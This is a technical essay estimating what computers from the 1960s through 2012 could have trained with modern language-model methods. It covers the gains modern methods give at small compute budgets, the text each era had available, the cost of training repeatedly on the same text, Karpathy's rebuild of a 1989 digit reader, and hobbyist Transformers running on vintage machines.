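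Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, went further with a redesigned LSTM. In 672 training runs between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, it reached a lower loss than a Llama-style Transformer at every budget. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, co-wrote the study, and its long passages of 8,192 tokens favoured the redesigned LSTM because attention needs more computation as passages get longer. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that recurrence itself scales badly, since the steep disadvantage was found in the LSTM as people built and trained it before 2017.

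A visitor from 2026 could still have offered just as much, since the redesigned LSTM is also a modern method, but different knowledge would have been valuable. A plain LSTM is slow on a graphics card because each step must wait for the one before. On the card used for *The Languini Kitchen*, it processed about 1,500 tokens a second, compared with 55,000 for a Transformer of similar size. A computer with one processor has far less parallel capacity to leave idle, so on a Cray-1A a well-designed recurrent network might have been as good a choice as a Transformer.

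Some methods also have little effect on the compute needed for a given loss but are valuable because large runs fail without them. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer forms of normalisation and learning-rate schedules make training more stable, which their measure hardly captures. This omission would be serious in a study of frontier models, but it matters much less for runs of 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP, because small networks rarely become unstable and a failed run takes little compute to repeat.

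For small machines, the more serious omission is newer methods. Gundlach and colleagues, who covered methods only up to 2023, found that the components introduced after 2017 gave a 1.3- to 2.7-fold saving. The saving in the NanoGPT speedrun was far larger, at 14-fold. The faster progress that Cotra and Denain measured at OpenAI began in 2026, after the periods these two results cover.

### Gains at three budgets

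The table gives the gain that seems defensible when the new method has the stated budget and both methods learn from the same text. The ranges for the LSTM in the lower two rows come from making the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger.

| Budget (FLOP) | Over a plain LSTM of 2012–2017 | Over a Transformer of about 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | about 8 | 1.3–2.7 |
| 10^18 | about 75 (30–240) | 4–14 |
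| 10^21 | several hundred (150–10,000) | perhaps 10–50 |

The figures in the 10^15 row come from direct measurements. At 10^18, the LSTM figure is a short extrapolation, and the Transformer range runs from the 3.7-fold gain for newer recipes to the 14-fold gain of the speedrun. No controlled experiment covers either comparison at 10^21. The second-column entry in that row is the 10^18 range multiplied by 1.5 to 1.8 for the Chinchilla rule and by two for mixture-of-experts, although such gains usually overlap.

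At 10^18 FLOP, the gain over a recurrent network with modern layers and training is only about twofold. Better text and methods together give about a 15-fold gain over the 2019 Transformer on exam-style questions at 10^19 FLOP, which is within the 12- to 29-fold range from retraining GPT-2. Multiplying a 1980s budget by 22,000 would overstate the benefit of modern methods by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

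## How much digital text earlier decades had

All of these gains depend on the laboratory having enough text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the text needed for a training run grows with the square root of its compute, so a thousand times as much compute requires only about 32 times as much text.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Words | Size as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2.9 million | 58 million | 40 million | 240 MB |
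| 10^18 | 91 million | 1.8 billion | 1.3 billion | 7.7 GB |
| 10^21 | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 40 billion | 240 GB |

### Collections before the web

In 1964 two linguists at Brown University released the Brown Corpus, an early standard sample of English for computers. *Manual of Information* (Francis and Kucera, 1964) gives its length as 1,014,312 words, from 500 samples of American prose printed in 1961. That is about 1.4 million tokens, a fortieth of what a training run of 10^15 FLOP needs. Each punched card held 70 characters of the text, with asterisk codes for capitals and most punctuation. Francis and Kucera called data preparation "a major bottleneck in computer work". They also got permission from the copyright holder of every protected sample, which would have been slow for a collection forty times as large.

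The Canadian Hansard, the parliamentary record that IBM used for Candide, was much bigger. IBM's researchers counted about 85 million words on the English side, or 120 million tokens. By the 20-to-1 rule, that would have been enough for a neural network of six million parameters, though MIT FutureTech describes it as just large enough to train an n-gram model.

In 1992 IBM researchers trained a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on 583 million words (about 830 million tokens) from many sources. It reached 1.75 bits per character on the Brown Corpus. The scaling formula gives about 1.2 bits per character, though on different text, for the 91-million-parameter model that 10^18 FLOP could train. IBM had nearly half the text needed to train that model.

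Other researchers had less text. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes text to universities, released about 350 million words of North American newswire in 1995 and the 1.75-billion-word English Gigaword in 2003. Even the *1 Billion Word Language Model Benchmark*, a standard test of the 2010s built from news pages crawled by 2011, has slightly fewer than the 1.3 billion words needed for a 10^18 run.

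More machine-readable text existed than shared collections contained. LEXIS began selling searches of full court opinions in 1973. In the 1960s, news agencies' teleprinters ran at about 66 words a minute and used a code that a computer could read from paper tape. A laboratory that recorded one wire around the clock would have collected up to 35 million words a year, almost enough for a training run of 10^15 FLOP.

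### The web

In 1994 one of the first search engines indexed 110,000 pages. Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles estimated that the web had at least 320 million pages in December 1997 and 800 million in February 1999. They estimated that the 1999 pages held about 6 terabytes of text without the formatting code, which is roughly 1.4 trillion tokens, including duplicates and text in every language. By January 2005 another estimate put the searchable web at 11.5 billion pages.

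Much of this text is useless for training. In a crawl from 2019, simple cleaning rules kept 156 billion of 1.4 trillion tokens of English pages, or about one token in nine. If the same share of the 1999 web was usable, it still held about 150 billion usable tokens, more than twice what a training run of 10^21 FLOP needs.

Google had collected text on this scale by the mid-2000s. In 2006 it published counts of word sequences that occurred at least 40 times in a trillion words of web pages. The sequences were at most five words long, so the release could not have taught a Transformer to use longer passages. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes n-gram models trained at Google on up to 2 trillion tokens. People outside the company got something comparable in 2011, when the non-profit Common Crawl offered an index of five billion pages to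 anyone.

These figures suggest that someone in 2005 could have gathered 40 GB of text, the amount used to train GPT-2, though a reader of dynomight's post doubted it. In 1998 Google's founders, then graduate students, described a crawl of 24 million pages that took up 148 GB. About 60 GB of that would have been text, by the ratio Lawrence and Giles found a year later, but cleaning would have left far less than 40 GB. A similar effort in 2005 could have drawn on a web hundreds of times larger than that crawl. OpenAI's selection method would have been harder to copy, because it kept pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved, and Reddit only opened in 2005. The Open Directory, a volunteer-edited list of several million sites, might have served instead.

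### Typing, scanning and storage

Before the web, a laboratory could pay people to type in text. At 10,000 characters an hour, a reasonable speed for a keypunch operator, typing the text for a 10^15 FLOP run would have taken 24,000 hours, or 12 people working for a year. At about $5 an hour, this would have cost $120,000 in the late 1970s, a small fraction of the price of a Cray-1A. Typing the text for a 10^18 FLOP run would have taken about 380 person-years.

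Scanning was an alternative by 1978, when Ray Kurzweil's company began selling a machine that could read many typefaces. As MIT FutureTech points out, good character recognition took computing to develop, but a laboratory could have used a poor version, though its models would have learned less efficiently from the text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compared models trained on scanned and human-typed versions of the same pre-1931 texts. Models trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as those trained on typed text. Correcting common errors with simple search-and-replace rules, which would run on almost any computer, raised this to about 70%.

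Storage was a smaller problem, because a program can read its training text in order without holding all of it in memory. In 1979 Brown University offered its corpus on tapes that held up to 6,250 characters per inch, or at most 180 MB on a 2,400-foot reel. The text for a run of 10^15 would fit on two reels, and the text for a run of 10^18 would fit on 43. A run of 10^21 would need about 1,350 reels, but by 2005 its text would have fit on one disk drive that cost little more than $100.

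### Training on the same text again

A laboratory that is short of text can go through it several times. Each complete pass is an epoch. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula that converts repeated text into a smaller amount of fresh text:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs count as 3.7 passes over fresh text, and sixteen count as 10.6. No amount of repetition counts as more than about 16 passes. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the result in practical terms: repetition does negligible harm up to about four epochs, brings useful gains up to about 16, and stops bringing gains at 40.

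This formula wrongly implies that repetition can never make a model worse. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models on 50 million to 6 billion different tokens and found that the loss on unseen text rises again after enough epochs. This happens because the network overfits, learning details of its training text that don't carry over to other text. Lovelace and colleagues therefore count repeated tokens at full value but add a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so it grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the text.

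Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text directly, by comparing each repeated run with runs on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs when the run used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it used 300. Compared with an equally long run on fresh text, the extra loss in bits per byte was about

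0.0203 × (R × N/U)^1.07

The 91-million-parameter model needs 1.8 billion tokens of training. With IBM's 830 million tokens, it would train for 2.2 epochs, and the repetition would raise its loss by about 0.002 bits per byte, which is negligible. With the Hansard alone, it would train for 15 epochs, and its loss would rise by about 0.25 bits per byte, a large increase for a model that should otherwise reach about 1.2.

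The effect of repeating text also depends on the kind of text. When Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of books, 16 epochs did no harm, but doing the same with computer code clearly raised the loss. Most early collections were prose, which tolerated repetition better in this test.

An operator training a model on text stored on tape would have to mount every reel again for each epoch. Running each reel several times before mounting the next would require fewer reel changes, but Chai and Xiong found that repeating each portion of the text consecutively like this raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. The operator could mount the reels in any order, since shuffling the portions within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte.

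Two techniques that need little extra computation can reduce the damage from repeating text. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, which makes memorising harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut the repetition penalty by about 70%. The other technique splits words into different tokens on each pass through the text. In Chai and Xiong's tests, it made results worse with up to four passes but lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte with sixteen.

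### The best model size when text is scarce

A laboratory that runs out of fresh text can only repeat what it has. Each repeat helps less, so more of the compute than usual should go to model size. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 250 million unique tokens and 5 × 10^18 FLOP. Under the ordinary scaling law, which counts repeated text as fresh, the best choice was 280 million parameters and 12 epochs, and this model reached a perplexity of 25.3. A model with 700 million parameters, trained for only five epochs with the same compute, reached a better perplexity of 22.9.

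This has a limit, because larger models also overfit sooner. When Chai and Xiong trained on one billion different tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters did so after fewer than four. They predict that the best use of 500 million tokens is to train a model with 164 million parameters for 5.3 epochs, which takes about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Within the range they tested, using more compute on the same text made the result worse. If the same proportions hold, the Hansard would have supported a training run of only about 10^17 FLOP.

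Lovelace and colleagues instead recommend continuing to enlarge the model while training for fewer epochs. The advice differs partly because Chai and Xiong used no weight decay and their main experiment had no runs with fewer than five tokens per parameter. A laboratory that knew about weight decay could probably have got more from the Hansard than one would expect from the 10^17 FLOP figure.

Extra computing can replace some of the missing text, but it takes so much that for most of the twentieth century, paying typists to enter more text would have been cheaper. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues used 200 million tokens and raised weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual level. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters together did as well as the standard method would with 3.75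 times as much text. Even at eight epochs each, training those five models takes about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, while a model sized for 200 million tokens by the 20-to-1 rule takes 1.2 × 10^16. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold saving in text, using models with 18 billion parameters in total.

### Which data methods could have gone back

Rules for cleaning text, such as dropping lines that repeat a menu or pages with too few sentences, need very little computing. A program can remove exact duplicates by calculating a short code for each paragraph, sorting the codes and deleting repeats. Computers were already sorting long lists on tape in the 1950s. Finding near-duplicates is harder, but researchers at the search engine AltaVista did it for 30 million pages in 1997.

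A trained quality filter would also need little computation. A simple classifier that adds up a score for each word takes perhaps a few hundred operations per token, while training a 91-million-parameter model takes about 550 million per token. Even if the laboratory scored fifty times as much text as it kept, filtering would add very little to the total computation. Some modern filters were trained on grades from a large model, but people could have done the grading. For FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, Llama 3 graded about 460,000 pages. At one page a minute, a person working full time would need about four years to grade that many.

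However, a laboratory with only the Hansard would have had to keep nearly all of it, so it would have got little of the 12-fold gain from better text.

Researchers in earlier decades could not have used synthetic text because, like ordinary distillation, it needs an existing strong model. Kim and colleagues found a partial exception when they trained eight 300-million-parameter models on the same 200 million tokens and had them generate text for a new model of that size. The new model kept 83% of the improvement from combining the eight. This method needed no outside model, but an earlier laboratory would have had to train all eight first.

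### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have recently trained models on text written before a fixed date, mostly to study history or forecasting. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 and trained TypewriterLM on them for about 2.6 epochs. Levine and colleagues trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. Luo and colleagues tested both models and GPT-2 on school science questions (ARC-Easy) and on choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag). Guessing would score about 25% on either test. The compute figures use the 6ND rule for TypewriterLM and talkie, and dynomight's estimate for GPT-2.

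| Model | Parameters | Text | Compute (FLOP) | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | before 1914 | 6 × 10^21 | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | before 1931 | 2 × 10^22 | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2, largest version | 1.5 billion | web, before 2019 | 10^21 | 50.8% | 48.8% |

TypewriterLM did worse than GPT-2 despite using about six times the compute, and talkie did only slightly better than GPT-2 with twenty times. Part of the reason is that some test questions require modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues trained a matching version of talkie on web pages with the same compute, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap between the two models. The models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and the mix of subjects in the training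 text explain much of the remaining gap. Given example programs in its prompt, talkie could write a few correct one-line programs in Python, a language released in 1991.

Old text is evidently good enough to train a capable model. But these corpora consist of books and newspapers that libraries scanned much later, so they don't show how much machine-readable text existed in 1930 or even 1990. Levine and colleagues believe they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, about a thousand times what IBM had in 1992. Even for Polish, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words from before 1918, more than twice what a training run of 10^18 operations would use. The paper also lists ChronoGPT, a series of models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The earliest of these are closer to what a laboratory could have built from the text available at the time.

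### Text and computing by decade

To compare the two limits, suppose that a laboratory in each period had one of the world's fastest computers for three months and used 25% of its rated speed. The web figures are based on 7.5 KB of text per page, as in 1999, and on keeping one token in nine after cleaning.

| Year | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Tokens available | Runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
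| 1964 | 6 × 10^12 | 4 million | 1.4 million (Brown Corpus) | text |
| 1977 | 3 × 10^14 | 32 million | 1.4 million (Brown Corpus) | text |
| 1985 | 4 × 10^15 | 110 million | 120 million (Hansard) | about even |
| 1993 | 3 × 10^17 | 0.9 billion | 0.8 billion (IBM) | about even |
| 1997 | 4 × 10^18 | 3.4 billion | 60 billion (web) | computing |
| 2005 | 7 × 10^20 | 49 billion | 2 trillion (web) | computing |
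| 2012 | 5 × 10^22 | 420 billion | 1 trillion (Common Crawl) | computing |

A laboratory could have fixed the text shortages of the 1960s and 1970s cheaply by having the missing text typed. This would have taken one person less than a year in 1964 and about seven person-years in 1977. The laboratory would then have run out of computing before it ran out of text. In the 1950s even that much typing would have been unnecessary, because a computer such as the IBM 704, at about 12,000 FLOP/s, could have used only about 300,000 tokens in three months.

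Between about 1985 and 1995, text was probably a tighter limit than computing power. Supercomputers had become fast enough to train on hundreds of millions of tokens, but typing that much text would have taken dozens or hundreds of person-years, and the web was still tiny. IBM's collection would have been enough with hardly any repetition. A university with only the 1995 newswire would have needed several passes over it to use a leading machine fully, and the resulting model would have been limited mostly to news.

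From 1997 on, anyone who could crawl the web had more text than a supercomputer could use. The margin became narrow again only in 2012. Common Crawl's pages included many languages and repeated visits to the same sites, so a laboratory that wanted only English might have had to train on some of the text twice. Smaller laboratories needed less text in every period. Even in 2012, six days' training on AlexNet's two graphics cards would have used about 2.3 billion tokens, which would have taken up less than 10 GB.

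## Modern methods tested on old machines and old problems

No published experiment seems to have trained a modern text model under the full conditions of 1985 or 1997, at the scale of the leading machines of those years. In partial tests, Andrej Karpathy applied modern methods to a problem from 1989, and hobbyists have trained or run very small Transformers on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s.

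### Rebuilding a digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network with 9,760 parameters to read handwritten zip code digits in images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation and made 23 passes over 7,291 labelled digits. The network then misread 102 of 2,007 new digits, or about 5%. Karpathy writes in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022) that this was, to his knowledge, the earliest real-world use of a network trained end to end with backpropagation.

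Karpathy rebuilt the network with a modern programming library, and his laptop finished the same training in about 90 seconds. His copy misread 82 digits, and a separate rebuild, *LeCun 1989 CNN*, misread 84. Neither matches the original exactly, partly because the 1989 paper leaves out some details of the wiring and the starting values. Karpathy also used different digits because he believed the original set was lost. He drew the same number of images from MNIST, a larger and later collection, and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels.

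He then changed the training method in four steps but kept the network the same size. Each row of the table adds a change to those above it.

| Change | Passes | Training digits misread (of 7,291) | New digits misread (of 2,007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1989 method) | 23 | 45 | 82 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 23 | 0 | 87 |
| AdamW optimiser | 23 | 0 | 72 |
| Shifted images | 60 | 123 | 43 |
| Dropout and a new activation function | 80 | 106 | 32 |

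The 1989 network had ten outputs and was trained to reduce the squared error between them and their targets, which were +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others. Karpathy replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. The network then overfit, learning every training digit but doing slightly worse on new ones. Switching to the AdamW optimizer reduced the errors to 72. AdamW also added a little weight decay, which may account for part of the gain.

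Karpathy's third change, shifting the training images at random by up to one pixel in each direction, had the largest effect. The network now trained on slightly different versions of the same digits, and he raised the number of passes to 60 to make use of the variety. Finally, he added dropout, which sets a random share of a layer's inputs (here a quarter) to zero at each step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. At the same time he switched to ReLU, a simpler activation function that suits dropout better.

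Together these changes removed about 60% of the errors, but they required 80 training passes instead of 23, about 3.5 times as many. Karpathy rounds this up to almost four times, which would have extended training on the Sun from three days to almost twelve. The finished network would have read each digit as quickly as the original.

This result can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain, because the 1989 method might never have reached 32 errors, even with more training. Karpathy found that extra passes with that method hardly helped.

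The individual steps are less certain than the total. With about 80 errors, a different sample of 2,007 digits would typically change the count by about nine, so the rise from 82 to 87 could easily be chance. The benefit of shifting the images is too large to be chance. That step and the last one accounted for 40 of the 50 errors removed, mainly by reducing overfitting. LeCun's team had few digits and went through them many times, as a laboratory with only the Canadian Hansard would have had to do with its text. A laboratory with plenty of text would have gained much less from such methods.

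The original digits also seem to have survived. Stanford University distributes a set of postal digits with exactly 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images, and Florida State University credits the same set to LeCun's group at AT&T. According to the encyclopedia article *MNIST database*, the 1989 network used this set, and two people who tried its test digits misread 2.5% of them on average. Some of the images are ambiguous or mislabeled. Karpathy's final network misread only 1.6% of its test digits, so his substitute set was probably easier. A network that matched the human error rate on the original digits would make about 50 mistakes, half of the 1989 network's 102. The 60% reduction may therefore be somewhat optimistic for 1989, and repeating the experiment on the Stanford data would be an easy way to check.

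Karpathy also tried a small vision Transformer with about the same number of parameters and operations, but couldn't match the original design with it. LeCun's network is convolutional, so its first layers apply the same few weights to every patch of the image and don't have to learn separately what a stroke looks like in each position. A Transformer has less of this knowledge built in, so it usually needs more data. The result is consistent with the evidence from text that the Transformer's advantage disappears in small runs. By Karpathy's count, reading one digit takes 64,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition. If the backward pass counts as twice the forward one, the 1989 training run took about 6 × 10^10 FLOP, far below the 10^13 FLOP at which an LSTM and a Transformer perform equally well in the fits by Gundlach and colleagues.

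### More data or a bigger computer

Karpathy tested the effect of more data separately. With 50,000 training digits instead of 7,291, and 100 passes, the 1989 method misread 54 new digits instead of 82. Adding the modern methods reduced this to 24, his best result.

The first of these comparisons changes the amount of training as well as the amount of data. The network processed 5 million images instead of about 168,000, or 30 times as many, which would have taken the Sun about three months. Most of the improvement probably came from the data, since extra passes over the small set had hardly helped. But getting that improvement in 1989 would still have required far more computing, as well as paying people to label 43,000 more digits.

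Karpathy concluded that if he had been transported to 1989, he would eventually have been unable to improve the system without a bigger computer. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because he never trained a larger network. The best evidence is that the gap between the network's error rates on training digits and new digits nearly closed. After the switch to AdamW, the network misread none of its training digits and 3.6% of new ones. After the last change, the rates were 1.5% and 1.6%, so there was little overfitting left to remove. When a network's error rates on training and new examples are similar, a larger network often helps. Karpathy had also run out of simple ideas by then. Many later inventions, such as layer normalisation, matter mostly in much larger networks.

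However, much faster computers already existed in 1989. The Sun averaged about 250,000 FLOP/s over its three days of training, while the Cray-2 of 1985 reached 1.4 billion on the Linpack test. A Cray-2 would have run this program well below that speed, because the network is tiny and was trained on one image at a time. Karpathy saw the same problem on an A100, a data-centre chip that was slower than his laptop at this task. Even at a twentieth of its benchmark speed, a Cray-2 would have finished the three-day run in about 15 minutes. Karpathy's scenario was limited to a workstation, and a researcher with time on a supercomputer could have done much more computation.

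### A Transformer trained on a PDP-11

In *ATTN/11* (2026), dbrll trained a Transformer on a real PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer with 32 KB of memory. The network has one layer and 1,216 parameters, and it represents each token with 16 numbers. It lacks normalisation and the feed-forward layers that hold most of a normal Transformer's parameters, but its attention mechanism is genuine.

The task is to reverse a list of eight digits. A conventional program can do this in a few lines, but the network starts without any information about order and has to learn which input position to copy to each output position. After 350 training steps, or 5.5 minutes, it got every digit right. It had seen only 350 of the 100 million possible lists but then reversed ten new ones without a mistake, so it had evidently learned the rule and not just memorised examples.

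dbrll's first version, in the programming language Fortran, would have taken about 6.5 hours on the same machine. The final version is about 70 times faster. It needs 350 steps instead of 1,500, and each step takes about one second instead of 15. The larger part of the saving thus came from fitting the arithmetic to the computer.

The program uses fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. In the forward pass, dbrll stores every value in 256ths, so 1.5 becomes 384 and 2.25 becomes 576. Multiplying these gives 221,184. The machine then divides by 256, which it does quickly by shifting the binary digits eight places, and gets 864. This represents 864/256, or 3.375, the product of 1.5 and 2.25.

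Gradients are often too small to represent in 256ths, so the backward pass uses 32,768ths. Multiplying a gradient by a value from the forward pass requires the same shift of eight places to return to 32,768ths, so the extra precision adds no time. The program keeps its main copy of each parameter in 65,536ths, using 32 bits. An update of 0.00125 would round to zero in 256ths and leave the parameter unchanged, but in 65,536ths it is 82 units. Today's developers keep more precise copies of their 16-bit parameters for the same reason.

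The hardest function for such a machine is the exponential, which the network needs to turn its scores into probabilities. dbrll calculated 256 values in advance and stored them in a table. The program subtracts each score from the highest one, divides the stored difference by eight and looks up the result. A difference of 1, for example, is stored as 256 and leads to entry 32, which holds e^−1, or about 0.37. Training doesn't need logarithms, because the gradient of the loss is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. A second table supplies logarithms for the progress report every 50 steps.

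Adam would have taken more memory and a slow square root and division for every update, so dbrll used plain gradient descent and set three learning rates by hand: 0.08 for the attention weights, 0.01 for the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each digit and position) and 0.0025 for the output layer. Setting the rates separately was enough on its own to cut the number of steps in the Fortran version from 1,500 to 600. The program and its data take up 19.2 KB.

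The 5.5 minutes do not include the search for these settings. dbrll first checked the arithmetic on a modern computer and did most of the tuning on an emulator. The modern tools were convenient but probably not essential, because a hundred trial runs on the real machine would have taken about nine hours, which was a long time on a shared computer of the 1970s but possible. In a video summarised by daily.dev, the same program finished in about 3.5 minutes on a PDP-11/44 from 1979.

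Each training step uses one list of eight digits, so 350 steps come to 2,800 tokens. By the 6ND rule the run took

6 × 1,216 × 2,800 ≈ 2 × 10^7 operations

or about 62,000 per second. These are operations on whole numbers, so they aren't strictly FLOP. The rule works surprisingly well for such an unusual network. It counts the embeddings, which the program looks up without multiplying, and leaves out the comparisons between positions, and the two errors nearly cancel.

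A training run of 10^15 FLOP, which would suit a weak text model of about three million parameters, is 50 million times as large as the reversal run. Reversal needs so little training because the model has only one short rule to learn, whereas a model of English has to learn thousands of words and how they combine. With Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the embeddings alone would need about 800,000 parameters at this width. A vocabulary of letters would fit, but eight letters are only a word or two, and Shannon's statistics over eight letters left 2.3 bits of uncertainty per letter.

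Memory would have limited this PDP-11 before speed did. At 62,000 operations per second, it could have done enough arithmetic in three months to train a network of about 63,000 parameters on 1.3 million tokens, slightly less text than the Brown Corpus. But dbrll's method uses eight bytes per parameter, so that network would need about 500 KB, about sixteen times the machine's memory.

### A Transformer in HyperCard

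SeanFDZ built *MacMind*, a Transformer with the same dimensions as dbrll's, using HyperCard and its scripting language, HyperTalk. HyperCard was Apple's tool for making interactive cards with buttons and text fields. The model learns a different rearrangement of eight digits, in which four stay in place and the others swap in pairs. SeanFDZ trained it on the old computer itself, running a Macintosh SE/30 overnight for about 1,000 steps. In the forum announcement *MacMind*, hammer32 described the accuracy jumping between 50%, 75% and 100% by step 193.

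A step takes about 58,000 operations by the 6ND rule. The Macintosh needed several seconds for each step, so it managed perhaps 10,000 operations per second, fewer than the older PDP-11. HyperTalk has no arrays, so the program stores its parameters as text separated by commas and has to find and interpret each number before using it. An old machine's speed at this work depended heavily on who programmed it and in what language.

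### Language models that only run on old machines

Several better-known demonstrations do produce words, but their models were trained on modern computers. AIToolly's *Soul Player C64* (2026) describes a Transformer with about 25,000 parameters that runs on an unmodified Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with a 1 MHz processor. The programmer trained it with Python and PyTorch, stored each parameter in 8 bits and put the result on a floppy disk. The Commodore takes about a minute to produce each token.

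Its fixed-point arithmetic at first divided the attention scores by too large a number, which left them nearly equal, so the network gave the same weight to every earlier token. Making the scores eight times larger fixed this. The replies are still poor. A user who typed "hey" got back "HELLO! RE SOUNDS ME. MEFUL!" Readers of adunk's thread *Soul Player C64* (2026) quoted the programmer's warning that the model "will produce broken sentences".

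The Commodore could hardly have trained this model. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running, so each token would take about three minutes. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a model with 25,000 parameters needs 500,000 tokens, which would take almost three years. Even dbrll's memory-saving method would need 200 KB, about three times the Commodore's 64 KB of memory.

A larger model needs a larger machine. Hackaday (2025) reports on a Commodore 64 version of a 260,000-parameter story model, which needs a 2 MB memory expansion. The same model also runs on an early Apple iMac (*TinyStories 260K for a 1998 iMac G3*). The most useful figures come from EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98*, which tested small Llama-style models on a second-hand Pentium II PC with 128 MB of memory. The company copied the trained parameters to the PC from a modern laptop. The last two columns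 below show how long it would take to train each of the two story models on that PC, assuming 20 tokens per parameter and the same arithmetic speed.

| Parameters | Tokens per second when running | Training tokens | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 39.3 | 5.2 million | 5 days |
| 15 million | 1.03 | 300 million | 28 years |

The time to run a model grows in proportion to its size, but training time grows with the square of its size because a larger model also needs more text. A computer can therefore run models far larger than any it could have trained. EXO Labs also estimates a speed of 0.0093 tokens per second, or almost two minutes per token, for a Llama model with one billion parameters. It based this estimate on a piece of the model that fitted in memory and on the speed of the disk.

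The five-day estimate is encouraging for small models, but the model EXO Labs downloaded also depended a good deal on its training text. Researchers at Microsoft had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write the stories, using only words a small child would know. Nobody in 1998 could have produced text that way, although people could have written or collected simple stories by hand. Developers also often train such models on much more than 20 tokens per parameter. *dasllama stories* describes a story model with 27.4 million parameters that was trained on 1.25 billion tokens in 15.5 minutes on one H100. By the 6ND rule, training took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The Pentium II would have needed about two centuries, while ASCI Red, the supercomputer of 1997, could have finished in about five days at 25% of its rated speed.

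The EXO Labs experiment ran a language model on a late-1990s computer with Windows 98, but the model's ability came from parameters trained in the 2020s, and the old PC did none of that training. Running a modern chess program on an old PC is a reasonable test of what that PC could have done, because much of the program's improvement is in its search code. Windows Central nevertheless links the EXO Labs experiment to a much larger claim, the technology investor Marc Andreessen's suggestion that AI might be further ahead today if companies had seized their opportunity in the 1980s.

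The demonstrations show that a Transformer needs no special hardware. The PDP-11 did every step of training, including backpropagation, with whole numbers and a small table, and the Macintosh did every step in a slow scripting language. None of the demonstrations shows that a model trained within those machines' limits would have been useful for language.

They also don't compare the Transformer with simpler methods. In nmstoker's thread *Autoregressive Language Model on the 6502 Processor*, about another tiny model for a 1980s home computer, one reader argues from experience that a simple table of word sequences would almost certainly do better at this size. That is plausible, since a table needs no training beyond counting and is very quick to use. The hobbyists could settle it by giving both methods the same text and memory, then measuring each one's loss on text that neither was trained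 on.

### The missing experiment

Each existing test meets only some of the conditions of the past. dbrll and SeanFDZ kept to the limits of real machines but used no text. TypewriterLM and talkie were trained on old text, but with more computation than any machine of 2005 could have delivered in three months. The NanoGPT speedrun and the re-runs of GPT-2 used modest amounts of computation, but they used modern web text and came after many trials on modern chips.

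Nobody seems to have combined the conditions at the largest scale a period allowed. For 1985, that would mean training a model of about six million parameters on the Hansard, within a Cray-2's 2 GB of memory and the roughly 4 × 10^15 FLOP it could perform in three months. The surviving machines are museum pieces, but a modern chip could do the same arithmetic under the same limits. An H100 at 40% utilisation would need about ten seconds. A network this small would use the chip less efficiently, but training would still take very little time.

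The difficult part would be enforcing the limits honestly. The researchers would have to count their trial runs toward the computing limit, because a laboratory in 1985 couldn't have tested hundreds of settings on a faster machine first. They couldn't use text generated by larger models, or filters trained with the help of those models. They would also have to simulate the old machine's memory and number formats, and estimate how fast it would run this kind of program, because a test on a modern chip can't measure that speed.

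For a 1993 version of the experiment, researchers could train a model of about 50 million parameters on 800 million tokens of text from the period, using about 3 × 10^17 FLOP. They could then test it on the Brown Corpus and compare the result with the 1.75 bits per character that IBM's trigram model reached in 1992.

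## What particular machines could have trained

Until somebody runs that experiment, the best answer for a given machine comes from combining the estimates of speed, efficiency and text. Multiplying the machine's speed by its utilisation and the running time gives the training compute, C. At 20 tokens per parameter, C equals 120 × N², so the number of parameters is

N = √(C/120)

The remaining checks are whether the model fits in memory, whether the network between processors can carry the traffic, and whether enough text existed at the time.

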